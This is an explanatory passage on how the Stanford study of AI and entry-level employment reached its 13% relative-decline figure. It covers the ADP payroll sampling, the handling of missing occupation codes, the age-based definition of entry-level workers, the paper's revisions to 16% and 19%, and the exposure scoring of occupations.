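# Data and methods behind the Stanford 13% entry-level employment finding

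## What the 13% figure says and when it was published

The Stanford 13% finding is an estimate of how far employment of young Americans in certain occupations fell behind after generative AI came into wide use. Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request, and the best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, published the estimate in August 2025, using records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. They have since revised the paper twice. The current version, from August 2026, leads with 19%, which measures something different, and the authors now call their results descriptive rather than causal.

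### The finding in full

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 13% "relative decline in employment" among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, even after controls for "firm-level shocks". The figure covers full-time workers at a fixed set of firms that use ADP. Between October 2022 and July 2025, employment in this age group fell by about 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth at the same firms.

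The occupations come from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the US government's list of jobs, which gives each one a code (those for computer occupations begin with 15-1). A separate US database, O*NET, lists the tasks in each occupation. For the 13% figure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team rated how susceptible each O*NET task is to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. A high score means that AI could affect the occupation's tasks, but it doesn't measure whether any particular employer uses AI.

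The exposure quintiles are five groups of occupations ranked by score, from 1 (least exposed) to 5 (most exposed). Software developers and customer service representatives are in quintile 5. Each quintile contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies widely. In the sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, a web page that updates the study's main series every month, quintile 5 held 38.3% of employment across all ages in November 2022. Quintile 1, the group against which the 13% is measured, held 6.4%, the smallest share of the five.

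October 2022 is the starting point because it was the last full month before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a report that the chatbot had more than 100 million active users by January 2023, but employers took longer to change how they worked. The dashboard page also summarises the team's February 2026 update. With their broadest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, and factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. This is a serious qualification for any figure measured from October 2022.

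### What the 13% does not measure

A relative decline is a fall measured against a comparison group, and it can occur even if no jobs are lost. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people, and one stays at 100 while the other grows to 115. The first group has declined 13% relative to the second, since 100 is 13% less than 115, but it still employs the same number of people. In the ADP data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles also fell in absolute terms, but by a smaller amount, 6% between late 2022 and July 2025.

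Much of the first-day press coverage omitted the word "relative". The Los Angeles Times, in *AI makes it harder for entry-level coders to find jobs, study says* (2025), identified the right group of workers but reported the 13% as an absolute drop in their employment. Shibu (2025), in *These Fields Are Losing the Most Entry-Level Jobs to AI*, applied the figure to everyone aged 22 to 25. Mousicos (2025), in *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study*, went further, saying that entry-level employment as a whole had fallen 13% "as a result of AI". That cannot be true of these data, because employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was roughly flat, with growth in less exposed occupations offsetting most of the decline elsewhere. Lichtenberg (2025), in *First-of-its-kind Stanford study*, kept both "relative" and the clause about firm-level shocks.

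The authors ran the regression separately for each age group, so the 13% does not compare young workers with older ones. CBS News got this wrong in *New study sheds light on what kinds of workers are losing jobs*, which described the 13% as a drop compared with more experienced workers in the same fields, as well as with people in less affected sectors. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract goes straight on to contrast the young with their older colleagues. The older groups have their own estimates, most of them much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

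The 13% is not a count of layoffs either, since employment in an occupation also shrinks if people leave at the usual rate and firms replace fewer of them. A year after the first version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, traced the divergence to reduced hiring and found no evidence that increased departures explained it. The decline can therefore reflect people who graduated in 2024 and never got a first job.

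There is also a small puzzle about the number itself. The regression works in natural logarithms, so its results come out in log points, each one hundredth of a log unit. For small changes a log point is close to one percent, and economists often use the two interchangeably. At this size they begin to separate. The text of the August 2025 paper has a decline of 12 log points, while the abstract and conclusion have 13%. The conversion depends on the direction:

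- Counted as a fall from the comparison group's level, 12 log points is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11.3%.
- Counted as a rise from the exposed group's level, it is e^(0.12) − 1, or 12.7%, which rounds to 13%.

The November 2025 version has the same mismatch, with 15 log points in the text and 16% in the abstract. A fall of 15 log points is 13.9% and a rise is 16.2%, so the authors seem to have converted the figures in both versions as if they were rises. The fit is imperfect, because the 2026 paper gives the first estimate as −11.7 log points, and only the rounded 12 converts to 13%. Converted as a decline, the original result is about 11%. The gap is small compared with the statistical uncertainty in the estimate, but "13%" slightly overstates the decline in the authors' own regression.

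### Three versions of the paper

| Version | Payroll data run to | Headline | What the headline measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Relative decline of the most exposed quintile against the least exposed, from a regression that compares workers within firms |
| 13 November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | The same kind of regression estimate, with two more months of data |
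| 12 August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Kept-pace shortfall: how far young workers' employment in the two most exposed quintiles stands below where it would be had it grown as in the other three |

The three-point steps in the headline column don't show a steady rise, because the 19% comes from plain headcounts, with no regression. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the shortfall on this same measure was already 15% in the July 2025 data, so it has widened by four points. When they re-ran the regression on data to June 2026, however, the estimated decline for the most exposed quintile was smaller than in the first version.

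They say they switched because the simpler comparison "requires no modeling choices". They also acknowledge that the within-firm estimates were more sensitive than the raw headcounts to improvements in their data processing. The drawback is that the 19% figure does not account for what was happening at each firm. It therefore measures something different from the 13% figure and is not an update to it.

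All three versions have the same title, which has made the history hard to follow. The Stanford publication page now shows only the August 2026 revision, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask readers who want an earlier version to email the lab. A reader who follows the link in an old article about the 13% will therefore find a paper that gives 19%. Any report from August 2026 or later that repeats the 13% is using the first version's figure. The confusion began before the revision. A May 2026 page from a college careers office, the Loeb Center's *AI is having 'a significant and disproportionate' effect on young workers* (2026), places the 13% drop "between 2022 and 2026", although the data behind that figure stop in July 2025.

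### From "impact" to "descriptive indicators"

The authors' language about cause changed along with the number. In the first abstract, they described their facts as evidence consistent with the hypothesis that AI was beginning to have a "significant and disproportionate impact on entry-level workers". In the November version, they put this more simply, as evidence "consistent with generative AI disproportionately impacting entry-level workers". In the August 2026 abstract, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the same facts "early, descriptive indicators" and contrast them with causal estimates. They add in the introduction that the work "does not estimate a causal impact of AI".

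"Consistent with the hypothesis" was already a hedge, and the first version included a warning that factors other than generative AI might have influenced the results, so it would be unfair to describe the change as a full retraction of a bold claim. The 2026 version moves the decline among young workers in exposed occupations, the leading finding in 2025, to second place behind the absence of widespread job displacement. The title still contains the word "Effects".

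One reason the authors grew more careful is confounding. A confounder is another influence that is linked to AI exposure and also affects employment, so its effect can be mistaken for AI's. Interest rates are an obvious candidate because they began rising in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared. If young people in exposed occupations tend to work at firms that depend on cheap borrowing, higher rates would have hurt their employment even without ChatGPT. The regression behind the 13% figure removes this kind of influence by comparing workers within the same firm in the same month. It cannot remove an influence that affects some occupations within a firm more than others. The authors' example in 2025 was over-hiring. A company that hired too many people in highly exposed jobs after the pandemic would later cut back on those jobs in particular.

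A pre-trend is a difference in trend between the compared groups that existed before the event under study. If employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a later gap may partly continue an older one. In August 2025 the authors wrote that exposure "did not meaningfully predict employment outcomes for young workers" in earlier years. By August 2026 they listed divergent trends before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, among the main reasons for caution.

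Headlines have not always reflected the paper's revisions. Less than two weeks after the authors released the 2026 revision, the technology site Slashdot shared a news report about it under the title *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

### From payroll record to headline number

The path from a pay record to the 13% has seven steps, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues laid them out in August 2025:

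1. ADP processes pay for firms with more than 25 million US workers. The authors keep full-time employees with a recorded job title, at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to July 2025. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month.
2. They sort the workers into age groups. Those aged 22 to 25 serve as the early-career group.
3. ADP's research team has matched each of more than 7,000 standardised job titles to an SOC code, using job descriptions and other information such as industry and location.
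4. The authors translate these codes from the 2010 edition of the classification to the 2018 edition, which the exposure scores use, and attach a score to each occupation.
5. They place each occupation in one of the five exposure quintiles.
6. For each firm and month, they count the early-career workers in each quintile.
7. They run a regression on these counts. It sets aside each firm's usual mix of quintiles and anything that affects the whole firm in a given month, and it measures how employment in each quintile has changed since October 2022 relative to quintile 1. For quintile 5 the answer is a decline of about 12 log points, which became 13% in the abstract.

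The authors calculate the August 2026 figure in much the same way up to the division into exposure quintiles, but they use extra months of data, match occupation codes to scores better, and fill in missing occupation codes. They then add up the headcounts across firms and compare growth in the two most exposed quintiles with growth in the other three.

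## The ADP payroll records and how the sample was built

Employers pay ADP (Automatic Data Processing) to run their payrolls, so the company has a continuous record of who works for them, in what job and at what pay. It serves more than 500,000 employers with over 26 million workers. That is one in six US workers and one in five in the private sector, according to Brynjolfsson's October 2025 note for ADP's research arm, *How representative is ADP employment data?*

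Before the Stanford study, Cajner, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve built weekly employment indexes for 2000 to 2017 from the ADP records (*Using Payroll Processor Microdata to Measure Aggregate Labor Market Activity*, 2018). The ADP data substantially improved forecasts of the official monthly job count and of later revisions to it, which is good evidence that ADP's headcounts track total employment. The Stanford study also needs each worker's age and occupation, and occupation is much harder to get right.

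### From 25 million workers to 5 million or fewer

For the August 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues narrowed ADP's records from 25 million workers to between 3.5 and 5 million a month, at tens of thousands of firms. They kept full-time workers aged 18 to 70 who had a recorded job title and whose employers use ADP's payroll product to maintain earnings records. Firms also needed earnings records for all 55 months from January 2021 to July 2025.

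The 2026 rules are nearly the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings, which excludes people who are on a payroll but not being paid. They count each match between a worker and a firm, so someone with full-time jobs at two firms counts twice, but fewer than 0.1% of workers in any month have full-time jobs at more than one firm in the sample.

To be in the sample, a firm must now appear in ADP's records for every required month through June 2026. A firm that left ADP in the autumn of 2025 is in the first version's sample but missing from every month of the 2026 sample, including the months when it still used ADP. The two versions therefore cover slightly different sets of firms, even for the same month.

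The public dashboard's sample shows how selective the rules are. It follows the paper's approach, with a five-year window ending in April 2026, and includes 25,000 firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that these firms employed 4.6 million workers with an occupation code in November 2022. The sample covers less than 5% of ADP's employer clients but roughly 18% of the workers ADP pays. Its firms average about 180 such workers each, compared with about 50 workers for ADP's clients as a whole.

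The ADP payroll records provide a larger sample than the usual source on employment by age and occupation, the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey of households. Since 2021, the CPS has covered between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, and only 10,000 to 12,000 of those records included earnings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count 250,000 to 350,000 workers a month aged 22 to 25 alone in the ADP analysis sample, all with earnings records.

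The difference in sample size matters when the authors divide young workers by occupation. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If their share of the CPS were the same, the survey would reach about 3,500 of them a month, or about 700 per exposure quintile, which is few enough that a swing of a few dozen respondents could look like a trend.

The ADP sample is large but may still be skewed, because it includes only workers whose employers bought a service from ADP. The CPS instead selects households at random to represent the country. Brynjolfsson calls ADP's clients a "convenience sample", a statistical term for data collected because they were easy to get.

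### Turning job titles into occupation codes

ADP's records contain job titles, but the exposure scores apply to occupations. ADP's research team therefore assigns a 2010 SOC code to each of the company's 7,000-odd standardised titles, such as "Enterprise content management manager" and "Plant documentation control specialist". The dashboard's sample covers just over 730 occupations, so on average about ten titles share a code.

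Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the results "estimated SOC codes". The codes can be wrong because two employers can use the same job title for quite different work. If the errors are random, they put some highly exposed workers in less exposed quintiles and some less exposed workers in more exposed ones. Such errors make any real difference between quintiles look smaller, but they don't create a difference where none exists.

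Changes in job titles over time would be more serious. If firms renamed their junior programming jobs after 2022 and the new titles led to a different SOC code, employment of young programmers would appear to fall although nobody had lost a job. As a partial check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured in the 2026 paper how often workers switch between exposure quintiles, and found no meaningful change over the period. Relabelling of existing staff is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The check is less informative about new recruits who arrive under a new title, since they have no earlier code to switch from.

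### Workers without a job title

ADP has a job title for only about 70% of workers. In 2025 the authors dropped the other 30%. This is harmless if the share of missing titles stays steady in every group, but a change in that share can look like a change in employment. For example, if an employer stops filling in the title field, its staff drop out of their quintile even though they still work there.

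Missing codes spiked in September and October 2025. The original 13% finding used data only through July, before the spike. The November 2025 version, which reported 16%, used data through September and had no method for filling in the missing codes, so its last month may be less reliable than the rest.

For the 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in missing codes from each worker's own history. They carry forward the worker's most recent code (forward-filling) or, if there is no earlier code, use the first later one (back-filling). For example, a customer service representative whose title goes blank in April keeps the March code, and a new recruit whose title first appears in June gets the June code for the months before it. The authors still exclude workers who never have a code.

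They report what this choice does to the raw headcount of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile:

| Treatment of missing codes | Employment in June 2026 (November 2022 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Drop workers without a code | 0.92 |
| Forward-fill only | 0.93 |
| Forward-fill and back-fill (the paper's main method) | 0.88 |

Employment in the least exposed quintiles grew under all three treatments, and the authors conclude that the choice "does not drive our findings". That is fair for the direction of the result, but the choice does affect its size, since a 12% fall is 50% larger than an 8% fall.

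The extra decline comes entirely from back-filling, partly because back-filling can add workers to November 2022 but not to June 2026. June 2026 is the last month in the data, so there are no later codes to copy back into it. If 100 young workers have codes in November 2022 and 93 have them in June 2026, the ratio is 0.93. Adding six back-filled workers to the earlier month lowers it to 0.88, even though no one's employment has changed.

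Forward-filling has the opposite weakness, since it has less history to draw on in the early months than in the late ones. It is also less useful for young workers, many of whom were hired recently and have no earlier code. A 45-year-old whose title is blank in June 2026 probably had one recorded at some point since 2021, but a 22-year-old in a first job may not have.

The same thing happens in less exposed occupations, so much of the distortion should cancel when the authors compare quintiles, as they do for the 19% figure. How much cancels depends on whether back-filling adds workers at a similar rate in every quintile. The distortion remains in estimates of absolute decline, such as the 11% fall in young workers' employment across the two most exposed quintiles.

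The authors also looked for patterns in which workers lack a code. The trends in missing codes differ little by age but more by industry, and the authors acknowledge they cannot prove codes are missing at random. The original 13% was calculated without either method of filling in missing codes, so it depends on the assumption that dropping the three in ten workers who lacked one did not change the comparison.

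### How the sample differs from the US workforce

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the sample with the Business Dynamics Statistics, an annual Census Bureau dataset on firms and their paid employment. Manufacturing and wholesale trade are overrepresented in the ADP analysis sample, while retail, hotels and restaurants are underrepresented. Large firms are also overrepresented, and very few firms have fewer than ten employees. Among both men and women, the sample has more people in AI-exposed occupations than either the CPS or the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger annual household survey.

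The industry mix of the young workers themselves is more telling, since they produce the headline result. The authors give it for 2022:

| Sector | Share of workers aged 22–25, ACS | Share of workers aged 22–25, ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Goods-producing | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% |
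| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% |

A third of the young workers in the ADP sample are in professional, information and financial services, compared with about a fifth nationally. The largest shortfall is in education, health and public administration, which is also the sector where the ADP results differ most from the national survey results.

The mix of jobs and employers within each quintile can distort the gap between quintiles. In this sample, the largest occupations in quintile 1 include freight labourers, industrial truck operators and packaging machine operators. The comparison group for the 13% therefore leans towards factories and warehouses, and a good or bad few years for those industries would move the estimate. Having too many exposed workers in the sample does not by itself exaggerate the gap, because the authors measure each quintile's growth against its own starting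 level.

Brynjolfsson notes that ADP's clients are concentrated in the Northeast, which may also affect the estimate. In the 2026 data, employment of the most exposed young workers fell about 13% in the Northeast, 21% in the West, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. If the analysis sample is also concentrated in the Northeast, that region's extra weight relative to the South and Midwest would make the national decline look somewhat larger.

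The standard remedy for such imbalances is to reweight the data, which ADP does elsewhere, for the *National Employment Report*, a monthly estimate of private-sector jobs that it publishes with the Stanford lab. ADP reweights its records by industry, state and employer size to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a government count that covers more than 95% of US jobs. It also corrects for what Brynjolfsson calls "growth bias". ADP's clients tend to grow faster than other employers, and employers that outsource their payroll are likely to be more profitable than those that don't.

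Brynjolfsson judges that these adjustments make the *National Employment Report* representative of US employment. That judgment does not apply to the study of young workers, which uses a subset of the records without the reweighting. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) states that the dashboard's sample represents neither the US labour market nor all employers that use ADP. The lab plans to use an expanded and reweighted sample in future versions. Until then, the 13% is most safely read as a result about full-time workers at a particular set of mostly larger, established firms.

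### What happens when only surviving firms count

ADP regularly gains and loses clients. When a company with 2,000 staff moves to another payroll provider, 2,000 workers disappear from the records without anyone losing a job. Requiring firms to have records in every month creates a balanced panel, which removes these false swings by holding the set of firms fixed.

It also removes real ones. A firm that went bankrupt in 2024 disappears from the whole period, including the years when it was hiring, and a start-up founded in 2023 never appears. What remains is a group of firms that have all survived and stayed with ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show how much difference this makes to total employment between November 2022 and June 2026:

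| Series | Growth |
|---|---|
| ADP balanced panel | +6.3% |
| ADP sample with firms free to enter and leave | −3.7% |
| Official nonfarm payrolls | +3.1% |
| Official private-sector employment | +2.8% |

The balanced panel grew about twice as fast as national employment, probably because surviving firms tend to be growing. The unbalanced sample represents the economy no better. It shrank while national employment rose, and it is noisier from month to month. Clients leaving ADP are a likely cause of the fall, though the records do not show whether a client left or went out of business.

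The 13% estimate depends less on total growth than on whether firm survival affects exposed and less exposed jobs differently. The balanced panel would understate the decline if the firms that closed had employed unusually many young people in exposed occupations, and overstate it if new firms had taken on the young people whom established firms had stopped hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the headcount comparison with the full set of firms, including those that enter and leave, and found similar results. Young workers' employment diverges by exposure in both samples, even though total growth differs between them by ten percentage points. This is fairly persuasive evidence that turnover among ADP's clients does not create the pattern.

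The check cannot cover businesses that ADP does not serve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave open the possibility that some entry-level jobs in exposed occupations have moved to new, small firms, which are scarce in ADP's records. Applications to start a business have run well above their pre-pandemic level. But the authors cite recent evidence that start-ups built around AI tend to be leaner and to employ more senior staff, so these firms are unlikely to employ large numbers of 23-year-olds.

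Restricting the sample to full-time staff creates a similar but smaller risk. If an employer cuts a young worker's hours to part-time, that worker leaves the headcount as if the job had ended. When the authors added part-time and temporary workers, the results were qualitatively similar, so a shift from full-time to part-time work does not seem to explain the decline.

The 2026 paper also uses a second balanced panel, starting in January 2018, to examine trends well before ChatGPT. This panel includes only firms present for 102 consecutive months, so the sample is smaller and selection for survival is even stronger.

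### Who can check the work

The ADP records are proprietary, and the authors' data-use agreement bars them from making the data public, so outsiders cannot rerun the study from the raw records unless ADP gives them access. The authors offer their code on request. Other economists can use it to inspect the authors' choices, but without the data they cannot test how different choices would have changed the results.

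ADP anonymises the firms under privacy rules, so the Stanford team cannot match them to outside evidence on which companies have adopted AI. The team therefore cannot run an obvious test of whether young workers' employment fell more at firms that use AI than at firms that don't.

Besides supplying the data, ADP supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab as a member of the lab's corporate affiliate programme and through a sponsored research project unrelated to the paper. The two organisations also produce the *National Employment Report* together. At a joint event in October 2025, the lab credited ADP's data with making much of the study possible (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Stanford+ ADP Webinar*, 2025).

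Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose the financial support and ADP's right to review the paper before release "to prevent the disclosure of confidential information". As they describe it, this right gives ADP no say over the conclusions.

ADP's chief economist promoted the study in a column the week it came out (Richardson, in *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data*), under a headline much firmer than the paper's own "consistent with the hypothesis". ADP benefits when researchers and the press find its records useful, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one answer about young workers over another, and nothing in the disclosures suggests that it tried to influence the result. The practical concern is that future work of this kind depends on ADP's continued cooperation. Access can end, as it did for the Federal Reserve, which received some of ADP's data "until recently", according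 to a Pew Research Center analysis from the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

The main public check is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, where anyone can download the occupation-level results behind the paper's charts and follow the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers. Users cannot change the filters, treat missing job titles differently or run the within-firm regression. The dashboard's set of firms also changes at each update, because the five-year window moves forward by a month. A revised figure for an earlier month may therefore reflect a different group of employers rather than new information about the original group.

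## How the study defined entry-level workers

In the Stanford study, "entry-level" means aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not sort workers by seniority or years of experience, so the 13% figure covers workers of that age whether they are new recruits or managers.

The 22–25 band is the youngest of six. The others are 26–30, 31–34, 35–40, 41–49, and 50 and over. The charts label the bands by career stage, from "Early Career 1" to "Senior", but the labels depend on age alone, so a 24-year-old who runs a sales team counts as early-career and a 52-year-old in a first office job counts as senior. The youngest band does contain managers, since the 2025 paper's charts include marketing and sales managers aged 22 to 25.

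Age matters here mainly as a stand-in for experience. The authors suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, which people learn from books and courses, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain on the job. Young workers have had less time to acquire tacit knowledge, so AI could replace more of what they offer an employer. If that explanation is right, a 25-year-old with seven years of experience should be safer than a new graduate of the same age, but the two count equally in the data.

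A broader definition of entry-level workers, covering ages 22 to 30, would have produced a smaller decline because the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations is much smaller among 26- to 30-year-olds.

### Working out ages from a year of birth

For privacy reasons, the authors see each worker's year of birth but not the exact date. They fill in the month statistically, using the national distribution of births published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

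The imputed birth month matters only at the edges of an age band. In June 2026, everyone born in 2001, 2002 or 2003 was between 22 and 25, whatever their birthday. People born in 2004 were 21 or 22, and people born in 2000 were 25 or 26, so the imputed month determines whether they belong to the 22-to-25 band.

If the authors assign each worker a random birth month, about one in eight people in the age band would not belong there, assuming birth years of equal size. By the middle of 2026, about half of the people born in 2004 had turned 22. A random draw would put half of the others in the band too, so about a quarter of that birth year would be included by mistake. The same is true of people born in 2000. None of those wrongly included would be more than about six months too young or too old. Errors this small should not affect the result. They occur in every occupation and recur in the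 same way each year, so they are very unlikely to create a gap that widens over time.

### Who is in the band and who is not

The 22–25 age band fits people who finish a four-year degree at 22 and go straight into full-time work. It covers their first job and roughly the three years after it. Someone who takes a master's degree first may spend only a year or two in the band, and most new doctors never appear in it because they are over 25 when they start. A 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer is also a beginner but is counted in the 35–40 band.

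People who start work at 18 have the opposite problem. A customer service representative who started at that age still counts as early-career at 25, despite having seven years of experience. From 18 to 21, when the job really was entry-level, the same person was too young for any of the six age bands.

The restriction to full-time staff excludes students with part-time jobs and probably many interns. The regression behind the 13% figure uses only firms with at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month, so it also leaves out young people who start at very small firms.

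These mismatches matter more because they are probably not equally common in every exposure quintile. Highly exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that a higher share of exposed workers first enter the labour market at 22 or later. In quintile 1, where the largest occupation is freight and warehouse labouring, many 22-year-olds will have been working for years. The age band therefore probably contains more real beginners in exposed occupations than in the comparison group.

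This difference could produce a gap between the groups even if AI had no effect. Suppose the exposed and less exposed groups each have 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and 30 leave each group every year. The exposed group replaces them with 30 new recruits, and the less exposed group with 15 new recruits and 15 existing employees who turn 22. If employers then cut recruitment by a third in both groups, the exposed group shrinks to 90 and the less exposed group only to 95.

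Brynjolfsson and colleagues also plotted employment of 18- to 21-year-olds by exposure quintile. Few people that age have finished a four-year degree, so the more and less exposed groups should depend on new recruits to a more similar extent. They found a divergence similar to the one in the main group, and also found it in jobs that do not require a degree. Both results make it less likely that the gap comes only from graduates starting work later. However, the sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is smaller and its numbers vary too much to show whether the decline is as large for them as for the main group.

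### A band whose members keep changing

Workers enter the entry-level age band when they turn 22 and leave it when they turn 26, so no one stays for more than 48 months. The 13% finding covers 33 months, from October 2022 to July 2025, so only people in the youngest 15 months of the band at the start could still be in it at the end. If ages were evenly spread, that was about three in ten of those in the band at the start. The 2026 figures cover 43 months from November 2022, which reduces the share to about one in ten.

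The study mostly compares different people, those who were 22 to 25 in 2022 and those who reached that age later. A software developer who was 25 in 2022 and has kept the same job is no longer in the early-career count. Normally a younger recruit takes the developer's place in the count. If employers hire fewer young people, the count falls even though the developer is still employed.

Ageing could distort the comparison if workers in exposed occupations began to move out of their age band faster than before. An exposed group with unusually many 25-year-olds in 2022, for example, would have shrunk quickly in 2023 as they turned 26. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how fast workers in different exposure quintiles age out of their band, so ageing is unlikely to explain the divergence.

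A firm that hired few 23-year-olds in 2023 will have few 27-year-olds in 2027 unless it recruits them from elsewhere. The longer the study runs, the more any shortage of young workers will spread into the 26–30 band, and the less useful that band will be for showing what happened to workers the change did not affect.

### Headcount and employment rate

The study counts the young people employed at the sampled firms, rather than measuring the employment rate, which is the share of all young people who have a job. Calculating that rate requires the size of the whole age group, including students and the unemployed, but payroll records cover only people on a payroll. The count can therefore fall because there are fewer young people or because more of them are at university.

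An imaginary town has 1,000 people aged 22 to 25. At first, 400 work in highly exposed occupations, 300 work in less exposed ones, and 300 are not working. The table shows four things that might happen next.

| What happens | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Employment rate | Change in exposed jobs relative to less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 300 | 70% | n/a |
| The age group shrinks by a tenth | 360 | 270 | 70% | None |
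| 50 people go to graduate school instead of taking exposed jobs | 350 | 300 | 65% | −12.5% |
| Employers cut 50 exposed jobs, and nobody affected finds other work | 350 | 300 | 65% | −12.5% |
| 50 people take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones | 350 | 350 | 70% | −25% |

If a shrinking age group reduces headcount by 10% in both kinds of occupation, the relative figure doesn't change. Simple population change therefore doesn't affect the 13% figure, but it can distort comparisons between age bands, such as 22–25 and 35–40, because some birth years are larger than others.

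Graduate school enrollment and job cuts look the same in employment data, even in the employment rate. Researchers would need to know who is studying and who is looking for work to tell them apart. Even then, the two would overlap, since some people stay at university because they can't find a job.

The last row shows the largest relative decline, even though total employment is unchanged. Each person who switches from an exposed job to a less exposed one widens the gap in two ways, by lowering the exposed count and raising the comparison count. Something similar may explain part of the gap in the actual data, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample stayed roughly flat. Headcounts alone cannot show how many of the young people in less exposed jobs would otherwise have taken exposed ones.

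Using totals also makes the results harder to check against government surveys. The Census Bureau advises users of the 2024 American Community Survey to compare rates and percentages "whenever possible" rather than population totals, partly because it changed how it estimates migration. ADP's counts do not depend on those estimates, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the advice poses a problem for their comparison with the survey, since their main outcome is a change in totals.

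### Defining junior workers by their jobs

Researchers with access to online résumés can classify workers by the seniority of their jobs instead of by age. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, did this with data from Revelio Labs, which compiles LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Revelio scores each position separately on the job itself (its title, firm and industry), the worker's career so far, and the worker's age. It averages the three scores and sorts positions into seven levels, from entry level to senior executive. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the bottom two levels as junior and the other five as senior.

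Age is also part of the seniority score, so the two definitions overlap. They differ most for people whose age and position don't match. Suppose a firm used to fill ten junior analyst posts with 23-year-olds and now fills them with 30-year-olds who have lost better jobs elsewhere. Early-career employment falls by ten under the age definition but may hardly change under the seniority definition, although the recruits' age and experience could place some of them at a higher seniority level.

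Promotions have the opposite effect. If a firm starts promoting its 23-year-olds after one year instead of two, it has fewer junior employees but just as many young ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore tracked promotions separately and found that they mattered far less than slower hiring. They also checked whether Revelio's classification had drifted over time and found no meaningful change.

Age is a practical measure because employers cannot change it as they can a job title, and payroll records do not depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded their position data a second time, in April 2026, to catch changes that users had added late. But seniority is closer to what most people mean by an entry-level job, so the Stanford data are better suited to showing what happened to young workers than to showing whether employers eliminated junior positions.

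*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), a study of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, uses two other measures. The first is the share of new hires who are junior, based on the position and the work history on the résumé. The second is the share of job advertisements that ask for no more than three years of experience.

The junior share of hiring can change differently from the number of juniors hired. If a firm that hired 40 junior and 60 senior people a year halves both numbers, the junior share stays at 40%, although 20 fewer juniors get jobs. If the firm instead keeps hiring 40 juniors but raises senior hiring to 100, the junior share drops to 29%, although just as many juniors get jobs. Lambert and Schindler therefore measure whether employers' preferences have shifted towards experienced people, which can happen whether or not the number of young people at work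 falls.

The choice of definition has complicated one dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's hiring analysis on the ADP data, using age in place of Revelio's seniority measure, and reached the opposite conclusion about whether AI exposure or remote work better predicts the fall in junior hiring. In their appendix they attribute the disagreement to differences between the samples, but in a footnote they name the definition of "junior" as another possible cause. The footnote is more convincing, because the sample and the definition changed together and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

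## How occupations were scored for exposure to AI

The 13% finding is based on an exposure score called β (beta). Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) developed it in *GPTs are GPTs*, a working paper that led to a 2024 article in *Science*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

"GPTs are GPTs" started from O*NET's descriptions of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. It assessed whether a large language model could save a worker a lot of time on each task.

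### The rubric and the formula

A task counts as exposed if a language model, or software that uses one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without making the result worse. The result is good enough if the person who receives it would not notice that AI had helped. Raters had to picture a worker of average skill with a laptop and the usual software for the job. They gave each task one of these labels:

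- **E0, no exposure.** AI saves less than half the time, or lowers the quality. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as demonstrations in person, also go here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot alone could halve the time. Typical cases are writing, translating, editing code and summarising a document of moderate length.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** A chatbot alone might not be enough, but it is "easy to imagine" software built on the model that would halve the time, such as a tool that searches a company's own records.

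Raters also had a label for tasks that need an AI system able to read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues counted those tasks as E2.

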